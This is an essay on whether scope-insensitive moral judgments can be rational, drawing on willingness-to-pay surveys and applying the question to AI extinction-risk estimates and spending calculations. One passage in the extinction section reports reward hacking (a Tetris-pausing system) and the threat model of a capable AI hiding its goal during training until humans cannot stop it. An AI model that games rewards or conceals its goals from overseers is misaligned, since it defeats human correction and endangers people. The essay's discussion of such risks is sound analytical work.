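# Can it be rational to ignore the numbers? Defences of scope-insensitive moral judgments, tested on human extinction from AI

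## Judgments that ignore numbers, and what a defence of them must show

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value an outcome almost the same even when the number of lives or goods at stake changes greatly. Researchers know it mainly from surveys of willingness to pay, the most a person says they would pay to obtain or protect something. People have offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, and have backed a plan to save 4,500 refugees more strongly when the camp was small than when it was large. Such judgments are usually considered a bias, because people's feelings don't keep up with the numbers, but there are also serious attempts to show that some of them rest on good reasons. If those attempts succeed, they bear on how much weight to give the largest numbers in moral arguments, including the number of people who would die if AI caused human extinction.

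### Chlorinated water in Herrin, Illinois

A much-quoted example about drinking water has the right dollar figures but the wrong death rates. In the usual version, yearly deaths from chlorinated water rose from 0.004 to 2.43 per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600, while the amount people would pay to eliminate the risk rose only from $3.78 to $15.23.

The numbers come from interviews that Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson ran in the summer of 1985 in Herrin, a town of about ten thousand people, and first described in *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method* (1986). Chlorine kills the bacteria in a water supply but leaves behind trihalomethanes, weak carcinogens whose cancers take 20 to 30 years to appear. Interviewers spoke with about 230 residents for around half an hour each. They compared the danger with lightning, air travel and stunt work, and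 also expressed it in cigarettes. On one card, the risk fell from the equivalent of smoking 65 cigarettes in a lifetime to 11. They then asked each resident for the largest yearly increase in the household's water bill they would accept and still vote for the town to install a carbon filter.

Each respondent priced three sizes of risk reduction, and chance decided whether those were three small ones or three larger ones. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, give these results:

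| Respondents | Deaths avoided per year, per 100,000 people | Share offering nothing | Mean yearly payment per household | Implied value of one life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.04 | 87% | $3.78 | $3,300,000 |
| Group A | 0.43 | 66% | $11.37 | $925,000 |
| Group A | 1.33 | 42% | $23.73 | $624,000 |
| Group B | 2.43 | 58% | $15.23 | $219,000 |
| Group B | 4.43 | 39% | $26.25 | $207,000 |
| Group B | 8.93 | 20% | $44.27 | $173,000 |

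(The last column is simple arithmetic: the mean payment, divided by the average household of 2.86 people and then by the reduction in risk. Carson and Mitchell do the same sum with a fitted curve and, on one way of cleaning the data, get $3.5 million at the top and $113,000 at the bottom.)

So the two famous payments correspond to risks of 0.04 and 2.43 deaths per 100,000, which differ by a factor of about 61. In a town the size of Herrin, the lower risk means one death every 250 years and the higher risk means one about every four years. The misquoted upper rate would mean 24 deaths a year.

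*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), a paper by psychologists of judgment, already gave the wrong rates. *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought them to many more readers. Both cite Carson and Mitchell (1995), *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, for the rates. It is unclear where the error began. (Carson and Mitchell themselves mistakenly write "per thousand" in one paragraph of the 2000 paper, though their tables and the card they showed to respondents have "per 100,000".) The 1995 article is a standard citation on scope insensitivity, but its abstract reports a test that rejects insensitivity to scope.

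The correction removes a factor of ten, but it is still puzzling that respondents offered only four times as much money to save sixty times as many lives. If anything, the fourfold rise overstates how much the number of lives affected the sums they offered, because most of it comes from more households offering something: 42 per cent for the larger reduction, against 13 per cent for the smaller. Among those who offered anything, the average was about $29 for the smaller reduction and $36 for the one sixty times as large. This comparison is rough, because these are different people, and the few who would pay to avert one death in 250 years may be unusually keen on clean water. Still, it looks very much as if people decided whether to contribute and then named a typical contribution.

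### What the error is supposed to be

No household's answer in Herrin was wrong on its own. A filter has no correct price, so a household that would pay $3.78 for a very small gain in safety has made no identifiable mistake. But taken together, the answers imply that a life is worth $3.3 million when the filter saves very few people and $219,000 when it saves more, even though the town and the cancer are the same. A council that took both figures at face value would spend fifteen times as much per life on the rarer deaths, and could save fewer people with the same budget.

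Economists have a formal version of this complaint, the add-up test, which Kahneman and colleagues take from Peter Diamond. The amount a person would pay for two things together should equal what they would pay for one, plus what they would pay for the other once they had the first (allowing for their being slightly poorer by then). Kahneman and colleagues think that stated payments will hardly ever pass the test. On their account, people picture one typical victim and convert the strength of the feeling into dollars, so the size of the group has little effect on the amount unless something draws attention to it.

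Yudkowsky uses the finding to criticise how people do good. If the amount people pay depends on an image, or on the "warm glow" of having done one's duty, it does not depend on the number of lives, and an altruist who relies on either will help far fewer people than he could. His remedy is to reason with the part of the brain that handles the "unexciting inky zeroes on paper". He says explicitly that the problem extends to human lives. Besides the water survey, he cites an experiment by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene in which a tenfold change in the number of lives saved made no difference to what people would pay.

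"Insensitive" can mean that people do not respond to the number at all, or that they respond too little. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, maintains that economic theory predicts only that people should pay more for more of something they want. It does not predict how much more unless one adds strong assumptions. He counts over 30 tests that compare separate groups of respondents, and argues that careful surveys can generally avoid finding no response at all. Herrin easily meets that standard, since the group with the larger reductions paid significantly more at every step. One can still object that people respond too little, but that objection needs a benchmark for how much they should respond.

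### Must value grow in a straight line?

Most critics take proportionality as their benchmark, so that saving ten times as many lives has ten times the value. A first reply is that the logic of preference does not require this. Suppose the value of saving *n* lives grows like the square root of *n*. Then saving a hundred lives is worth ten times as much as saving one, each further life adds a little less than the one before, and saving more lives is always better. Someone who valued lives this way might be callous but would not be contradicting himself. The Herrin data fit a curve of this kind. In Carson and Mitchell's estimates, payment rises with the risk reduction raised to a power of 0.36 or 0.54, depending on how they clean the data, whereas proportionality would require a power of 1. Doubling the deaths avoided therefore adds between 29 and 45 per cent to the payment.

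Proportionality has problems too. A reader responding to *Scope Insensitivity* pointed out that if he would give $100 to save ten swans, proportionality commits him to giving $1 million, which he does not have, to save 100,000. Long before he ran out of money, each further dollar would be harder to give up than the last, so the amount he would pay must rise more slowly than the number of swans, even if the value he places on saving them rises in proportion.

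This reply usefully shows that a flat response is not in itself a contradiction, but it explains the Herrin results less well. Few households would notice the difference between $4 and $15 a year, so budget limits cannot account for much of the flatness, and Kahneman and colleagues dismiss them for this reason. Carson and Mitchell concede that under the standard theory payments should rise almost in proportion to small changes in risk, and a change from 0.04 to 2.43 in 100,000 is small.

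No rising curve can fit two of the rows in the table, because group A offered $23.73 to avoid 1.33 deaths while group B offered $15.23 to avoid 2.43. The likely reason for the difference is also that 1.33 was the largest reduction on group A's list and 2.43 was the smallest on group B's. Carson and Mitchell think respondents were strategically bidding up the option they hoped the town would choose. People could equally be judging whether a quantity is big or small by comparing it with the others on their list. No one gave both answers, so no one was inconsistent, but it is hard to believe that both payments reflect a settled view about the worth of a life.

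### Explaining a judgment and defending it

A psychological explanation of scope insensitivity identifies its cause. A rational reconstruction shows how a judgment that looks like an error follows from reasons a sensible person could hold. The two are easy to confuse. People may well decide how much to donate by picturing a single victim, but picturing only one is no reason to care no more about a thousand. Conversely, a philosopher can find an excellent reason for giving the same response whatever the number, even if nobody who responded that way ever thought of it. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. Carson remarks that economists care little about motives so long as the person really would pay. But anyone asking whether the judgment is *rational* has to consider those motives.

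We can then ask three questions about any proposed defence. Does it match what people do, including the cases where they do respond to numbers (fit)? Is the consideration it appeals to a good one (reason)? Does it still hold when the harm is the death of everyone (reach)?

The answers can differ. For example, the defence from limited means holds that people offer similar sums for small and large causes because they have only so much to give. This is a good reason, since nobody can owe more than they have, but it fits Herrin badly, for the reason just given. It is also doubtful how widely the defence applies. A limited budget caps the total a person gives, but it doesn't settle where someone with $100 to spare should give it when one appeal would save a single life and another would save a million.

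People can rank options differently when they judge them side by side (joint evaluation) than when they judge them one at a time (separate evaluation). Kahneman and colleagues asked museum visitors how much moral satisfaction they would get from helping with damage to coral reefs or with a bone-marrow cancer among the elderly. The reefs scored 3.54 among visitors who saw them first, and the cancer scored 2.84 among visitors who saw it first. Once visitors had seen both problems, the cancer scored higher, at 4.18 against 3.24 for the reefs. Anyone defending scope insensitivity therefore has to say which kind of judgment they are defending, because groups who each saw one number could respond alike even if every person in them would choose the larger number on seeing both.

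The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one in a hundred chance of saving 1,000 people is therefore worth ten lives in expectation. To aggregate is to add up different people's gains and losses, for example by counting enough mild headaches as together outweighing one broken leg. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone, as a stranger's need for blood is a reason for every suitable donor to give. An agent-relative reason depends on who is acting. If the patient is her son, a mother has a reason to give that the other donors lack.

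Some defenders of scope-insensitive judgments argue that survey respondents are answering a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask, or are offering what would be a fair share if everybody gave. Others hold that the proportion of a group saved matters as well as the number, that the end of humanity is a different kind of loss from the deaths that make it up, or that value is bounded, so that no number of added lives can take it past some finite limit. Others start from claims. A claim is one person's moral demand for help, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Some of these defenders deny that many weak claims can outweigh a strong one, while others accept partial aggregation, on which claims add up against a stronger claim only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. They also disagree about whether to assess a risky act ex ante, by each person's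 prospects beforehand, or ex post, by the harms people would suffer in the outcomes. Other defenders focus on the person acting, arguing that one contribution among thousands changes too little to matter, or that everyone has a prerogative to give their own life and projects more weight than an impartial sum would. Finally, some people refuse to let a minute probability of an astronomical payoff decide what they do.

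## The extinction test case: what is claimed about AI, in numbers

In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers about the risk of human extinction from AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The question also covered other outcomes, and only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, so the figure may not reflect what AI researchers in general think about extinction. Still, a 10 per cent risk is far larger than the minute probabilities of astronomical payoffs that some people refuse to act on.

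The worry is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, and systems have often earned the reward in ways nobody intended. One paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a far more capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until people could no longer stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, lists engineered viruses and cyberattacks among the things it could then use against us. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making such a virus is much harder than it sounds, because the sequence, temperature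 and order of the steps all have to be right. He thinks most attempts would fail.

### The estimates

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which contacts people who have published at leading AI venues. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 of them responded. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI's progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives that round's median and mean for the extinction question in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

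That same month, several researchers publicly gave numerical estimates of the risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the study of whether AI systems do what people intend), then gave an estimate. *'AI could kill all humans'*, in Financial Express, notes that this was his personal view and that he rates the risk from today's models as low. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in IBTimes Australia, reports that Hinton endorsed a similar figure on the BBC. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gave their estimates in interviews with the non-profit Palisade Research.

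| Who | When | What would happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher (in Shulman and Thornley) | 2020 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment; no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,489 AI researchers (SMARTmania) | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
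| Evan Hubinger (Financial Express) | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton (IBTimes Australia) | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda (SMARTmania) | 2026 | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving (SMARTmania) | 2026 | Extinction | About 50% |

The 10 per cent figures in the last column are answers to different questions, so they don't show agreement. A future in which machines permanently ruled eight billion living people would count in the surveys, even if nobody had died. The period each estimate covers matters as much as the outcome. If Ord's 10 per cent is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 1 per cent per decade, a tenth of Hubinger's figure for the next decade.

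Other panels have considered much smaller disasters, so their results can't be used as estimates of extinction. This spring the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the accuracy of experts and practised forecasters, asked about AI killing at least 10 per cent of the world's people, according to insider.gr's account of a *Bloomberg* analysis. That could leave more than seven billion alive. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more. But "catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a financial crash with no deaths could qualify.

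### How far to trust them

Nobody can check these numbers against past frequencies because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, no catastrophe has ever killed five billion people. Hinton himself says "nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects that the predictions are not falsifiable. Some estimates can be broken into parts. Ord multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, so halving either number halves the result.

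*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes. For the observed mechanisms, it cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. According to that report, progress is real but uneven, and success in one setting does not establish reliability in another. The step from severe disruption to a permanent outcome is the most uncertain. A respondent who follows AI closely has some expertise about the observed mechanisms but rather less about what it would take to kill everyone.

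Wording and selection also affect the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to two descriptions of very capable AI in the survey, "high-level machine intelligence" and the full automation of labour, which sound nearly the same but received median forecasts more than 69 years apart. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question itself. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that four versions of that question all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023, and that 95 per cent of the people who began the survey finished it. The completion rate is a fair reply to the charge that pessimists stayed while others dropped out, but it doesn't rule out bias in who began the survey.

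It isn't clear whether the missing people would raise or lower the result, since a survey of people who build AI may also attract those who are most hopeful about it. Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a slightly altered version of the question at a public event at Harvard and found an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

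*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. Their agreement with the human respondents adds little independent evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about these surveys.

The spread of human opinion is more informative than its middle. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents to the 2024 survey answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found similar disagreement when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematicians put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent,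 others called the evidence very weak, and still others declined to give an estimate.

Many informed people take the 10 per cent figure seriously, though nobody has measured the risk. The extinction test case uses 10 per cent as the claimed risk over the next decade and 1 per cent, which is close to Ord's figure for a single decade, as a cautious alternative.

A commenter on Hanania's essay argues that we should adopt very similar policies whether the chance of extinction is 2 per cent or 17 per cent, since in either case we should try to make the risk far smaller. This looks like scope insensitivity applied to probabilities, because removing the larger risk would save more than eight times as many lives in expectation. But the commenter has a point, because we can't tell from the size of a risk how much a particular policy would reduce it.

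### Eight million lives in expectation

Arguments about AI and extinction often conflate how many living people would die, how much an act changes the probability of extinction, and how many future people would never exist.

The number of living people is the only one of these that anybody knows well. Scripps News gives 8.3 billion, and the test case uses a slightly lower 8.2 billion. If a policy lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage point, the lives it saves in expectation are:

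0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

People already use this sum to make decisions. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, sets out the reasoning: if mathematicians can cut the risk by 0.1 per cent, they save over eight million lives in expectation. (He must mean percentage points. Removing 0.1 per cent *of* a 10 per cent risk would save 820,000.)

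The level of risk does not appear in the sum. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 saves as many people in expectation as cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.9. The level only sets a maximum, since removing the whole risk would save 820 million people in expectation at 10 per cent and 82 million at 1 per cent. The surveys do not give the size of the change, which matters most to anyone choosing what to do, so the 0.1 point in the test case is an assumption.

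The policy makes no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. It would never save exactly 8.2 million people, but its expected value is the same as that of saving 8.2 million for certain. Some defenders of scope-insensitive judgments would not rank the two options equally.

The benefit to each person looks modest. Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade lowers a person's chance of dying by about 10 in 100,000 per year. That is close to the largest reduction that Carson and Mitchell offered households in Herrin, who were willing to pay an average of $44 a year for it.

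These figures leave out the people who would have been born later. There could be astronomically many of them, and if each counts as much as a person alive today, together they would far outweigh the 8.2 billion now living. The calculation for the living doesn't depend on how much we count future people.

If we count only the living, however, extinction is just the largest of the large death tolls. A 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a disaster that kills five billion people saves five million lives in expectation, about three-fifths of the figure for extinction. But extinction differs from every smaller toll in leaving no survivors. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". Nobody would be left to send help or grieve, and there would be no larger unharmed population to make the victims look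 like a small share. There would be no later generations either, so nothing lost could be rebuilt. A defence of scope insensitivity that works for 200,000 deaths may implicitly depend on there being survivors.

### From lives to dollars

In their chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley try to justify large public spending from the interests of living people alone. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's figure for AI with 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war, they get a risk of at least 17 per cent per century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

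They propose a package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, each American's risk of dying in one falls by 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.

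Shulman and Thornley convert lives saved into money using the value of a statistical life, which is what many people together would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one life saved. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million, the package is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of that would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate and less cautious figures elsewhere, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

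The argument depends on the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which has thin support. That support is a thought experiment in which we imagine a vast set of worlds that match our evidence about our own, plus the claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. An expert who thinks AI safety research achieves nothing has no reason to accept that claim, even though one in a thousand sounds like a low bar. Most of the money would go to biological defences, and at most about $10 billion to AI.

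A programme aimed at AI alone can be justified by a far smaller reduction in risk. On the same cautious values, and counting only American lives, a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by about one in 120,000.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP as they cut back economic activity to avoid it. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

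His model asks how much a selfish person would give up now to be more likely to enjoy the rest of their life. At the best level of spending, the share of income spent on safety, divided by the share left for consumption, equals the product of three factors:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent
- the risk itself
- the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption

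With deliberately low guesses of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, the product is 1.8 per cent. The full model uses more optimistic assumptions about spending, namely that half of a 1 per cent risk could in principle be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Giving some weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the best share of GDP to spend to 29.5 per cent.

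Jones also ran ten million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, in which the risk never exceeded 2 per cent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent and the other assumptions are unchanged, even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. His result depends on the level of risk because he assumes that spending removes a fraction of whatever risk exists.

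In his *Discussion* of the paper, Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed called it "admirably bold" and noted the huge uncertainty about its parameters. Jones himself told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Both calculations depend on an assumption about scope insensitivity. Shulman and Thornley apply the same price per life however large the reduction in risk, whereas the Herrin households were willing to pay less per life as the reduction grew. At the $173,000 per life implied by the largest Herrin reduction, saving 181,500 lives is worth about $31 billion. Even tripled for inflation, that is far below the package's $400 billion cost. At the $3.3 million implied by the smallest reduction, the total is about $600 billion. So a government that took such answers at face value could approve or reject the package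 depending on which answer it used.

The higher price is better supported, since American agencies base it mainly on the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, and the cancers at issue in Herrin were decades away. Jones's model accounts for people's limited means and still gives very large sums.

### A government, a donor and an employee

These sums suit a government best. It may be able to bring about the whole 0.1 point by itself, and it spends other people's money, so it owes them a justification. It also answers to its own voters. About 330,000 of the 8.2 million lives saved in expectation are American, and a voter in Ohio may ask why the government should count the other 7.9 million when it sets its budget. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could keep up a policy that benefits its living citizens, but would lose most voters' support if it imposed extreme burdens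 on them for the sake of future generations.

A private donor with $1,000 can change the risk of extinction very little. If $10 billion spent on AI safety lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and every dollar contributed equally, the donor would lower it by one in ten billion, saving 0.82 of a life in expectation. If the same $10 billion achieved only a hundredth as much, the figure would be 0.0082. A donor who gave the $1,000 to a hospital instead could quite possibly meet the patient it helped.

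The employee of an AI company may not know whether their work raises the risk or lowers it. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Unlike the donor, an employee who stays might be helping to cause the deaths, and is paid for it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, interviewed in the same series as Nanda, invites viewers to be suspicious of her for that reason.

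## Paying the same to save 2,000 birds or 200,000

Governments and courts sometimes need a price for things that nobody sells, such as a clean river or a flock of wild geese. Contingent valuation means asking people in a survey what they would pay, as Mitchell and Carson did in Herrin. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes it as a way to estimate nonuse value, the value people place on something simply because it exists. Most people who would be sorry to hear that geese are dying will never travel to see one, so their purchases don't show how much they care.

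*Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010, essentially a reprint of a 1992 monograph) describes what is now the standard example of scope insensitivity. Visitors to shopping malls in Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die when they land on ponds of waste oil. Nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Each person saw only one number and could write down any sum they would pay. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

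These averages are means, so in groups of a few hundred people a handful of $1,000 answers can move them by several dollars. The small fall and the small rise may both be chance. The puzzle is that a hundredfold increase in the number of birds made almost no difference. If we treat the answers as prices, a bird is worth 4 cents when 2,000 are dying and less than a twentieth of a cent when 200,000 are.

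The survey appeared during a legal fight over the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Counting nonuse value could have greatly increased the damages Exxon would owe. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, recounts how a group of economists declared the method invalid, many of them in a 1993 volume that grew out of work for Exxon. They cited the bird survey as evidence. Carson and Mitchell were on the other side and helped run a survey for the State of Alaska. A government panel that included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow then reviewed the dispute. It took the critics' evidence very seriously and recommended that surveys test whether people would pay more for a larger benefit. But it concluded that a survey that followed its guidelines could be about as reliable as market research on a new product.

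Defenders of contingent valuation criticise how Desvousges and colleagues ran their survey. Carson thinks people have little reason to concentrate when an interviewer stops them in a mall. Letting people write down any sum may also have been a mistake. Bishop cites a study by Bateman and Brouwer in which answers varied with scope when people said yes or no to a stated price, but not when they answered an open question. The Atlanta questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent" of the whole bird population, so anyone who noticed those phrases more than the counts was comparing three small amounts.

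These complaints make the survey poor evidence of what people would say after careful thought. But they don't explain how respondents arrived at $80, since even a shopper in a hurry has to base the figure on something.

### When more is not worth more

Occasionally, people who won't pay more for a larger number are correctly reporting what they want. Bishop describes a survey by Heberlein and colleagues in northern Wisconsin, which then had about 200 wolves. People there would pay more to raise the number to 300 than to raise it to 800, because many of them feared for their pets, their livestock and the local deer. That is a good reason to prefer the smaller increase, but it is hard to see how a similar reason could apply to saving waterfowl from oil.

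Powe and Bateman found that people can also fail to respond to scope because they think the larger project is unrealistic, in which case they are right to discount it. But such doubts can't explain much of the Atlanta result. For $80 and $88 to be proportional to the number of birds they expected to save, respondents would have to think the nets were about 90 times less likely to work for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

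### A rating in dollars

Kahneman, Ritov and their co-authors propose that the sums people state express attitudes rather than prices. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), they asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy various threats to public health and the environment. They also collected other measures of attitude, including ratings of each threat's importance. Across 16 issues, the average sum rose and fell closely with the average importance rating.

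Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, used what they call the headline method. Respondents read a one-line statement of a problem, like a newspaper headline, and one sentence describing a possible measure to address it. Some said how much they would voluntarily contribute. Others rated their opinion of the measure, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Kahneman and Ritov argue that the different questions measure much the same public attitudes.

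Kahneman and Ritov contrast two models of what a respondent is doing. On the purchase model, which contingent valuation assumes, she is buying some bird protection and saying what it is worth to her. On the contribution model, she is supporting a cause. Purchases and contributions follow different rules. A shopper who offers less for two loaves than for one has made a mistake, but they found that people sometimes offered smaller contributions to a measure that achieved more. They think attitudes explain this better than economic value does.

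Kahneman and Ritov acknowledge that a one-line headline is a much cruder survey than a half-hour interview. They suggest borrowing the Scottish verdict of "not proven", so that economists who run fuller surveys have to show that their answers don't have the same faults.

On the attitude account, the $80 is a rating expressed in dollars. Suppose a woman rates the seriousness of the oil ponds at seven out of ten. She might say seven whether she has read about 2,000 deaths or 200,000, because the scale has a top and she is using it to compare the bird deaths with other problems, from litter to nuclear war. Nobody would conclude that she values each of the 2,000 birds at 0.0035 of a point. If the researcher gives her a dollar scale and she uses it the same way, the mistake is arguably his for dividing her answer by the number of birds.

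### Buying moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, had already offered a slightly different explanation, that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing (a "warm glow") rather than for bird protection. Giving eighty dollars brings about as much satisfaction when the cause is small as when it is large.

Their main evidence was the embedding effect, which occurs when the value of a good depends on whether people price it alone or as part of something bigger. They telephoned residents of the Vancouver area and split them into three groups. Group 1 priced a long list of environmental services that included parks, wildlife, clean air and water, waste disposal and preparing for disasters. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of *that* should go to rescue equipment and staff. Group 2 started with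 disaster preparedness, and group 3 priced only the rescue equipment and staff. These are the mean answers, as Bishop gives them:

| Good | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the environmental services | $136 | not asked | not asked |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | not asked |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Each group offered roughly the same sum for whatever it heard about first, although the list includes disaster preparedness, which in turn includes the rescue equipment. The medians did not differ significantly either. People offered $123 for the rescue equipment by itself, almost nine times the $14 they offered when it came at the end of the list. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that researchers can get nearly any value they like by choosing how much to include in the question.

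The second oddity may be less damaging than it looks. Members of group 1 had to divide a sum they had already named, and they could see everything else the money had to cover. Members of group 3 had nothing to compare the rescue equipment with. The gap between $14 and $123 is therefore partly due to the difference between joint and separate evaluation. It would be strange for people to give a tenth of the list nearly as much as the whole list when they could see both, but the people who could see both didn't do this.

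To connect the sums with moral satisfaction, Kahneman and Knetsch asked a separate group of people how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and found that these ratings predicted how the causes ranked by willingness to pay. *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?* (Nickerson, 1995) reconsiders the inference that people are buying satisfaction. That inference is open to doubt, partly because ratings of importance predict payments too. People presumably find it more satisfying to help with problems they consider more important, so both ratings would track payments whether satisfaction or importance was the motive. Both would also track payments if people simply paid more for the things they valued more. A correlation across causes therefore can't show that respondents are buying satisfaction. It is also weak evidence about scope, because a cause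 may rank high whether it involves a thousand birds or a million.

### What warm glow predicts

Kahneman and Knetsch took the idea of a warm glow from the economist James Andreoni, who had introduced it in 1989 to solve a puzzle about charity. Suppose a woman gives $50 a year to protect grizzly bears, and all she cares about is how well protected the bears are. If the government taxes her $10 and spends it on bears, she should cut her gift to $40, since the bears are then exactly as well off as before. Real donors cut their gifts by much less than this. Andreoni's solution was that people also get something from the act of giving. In a simple version of his model, a person's wellbeing is

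U(x, G, g)

where x is what she consumes, G is the total that everybody gives to the cause, and g is her own gift. Her gift counts twice, because it is part of G and also matters to her separately.

Bishop separates the two effects with two thought experiments. In the first, the woman isn't allowed to give, but a stranger gives the same amount, so any gain to her comes from the bears being helped. In the second, she gives, but somebody else cancels a gift of the same size, so the bears get nothing extra. If she is still glad she gave, her gladness is warm glow. A pure altruist would pay only for the first situation, and a pure egoist only for the second. Andreoni calls people who would pay for both impure altruists.

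Experimenters have since tested something like the second case in the laboratory, using a charity that received the same total whatever the participants gave. More than half of the participants still gave, and the average gift was about a fifth of the money they had. So some people do give for the warm glow, at least when the sums are small.

But Bishop points out that warm glow alone doesn't predict flat answers. A pure egoist would offer the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. An impure altruist gets her warm glow in either case, but she also cares about the birds, so she should offer more to save more of them. The average answer will be flat only if egoism dominates for a large share of respondents.

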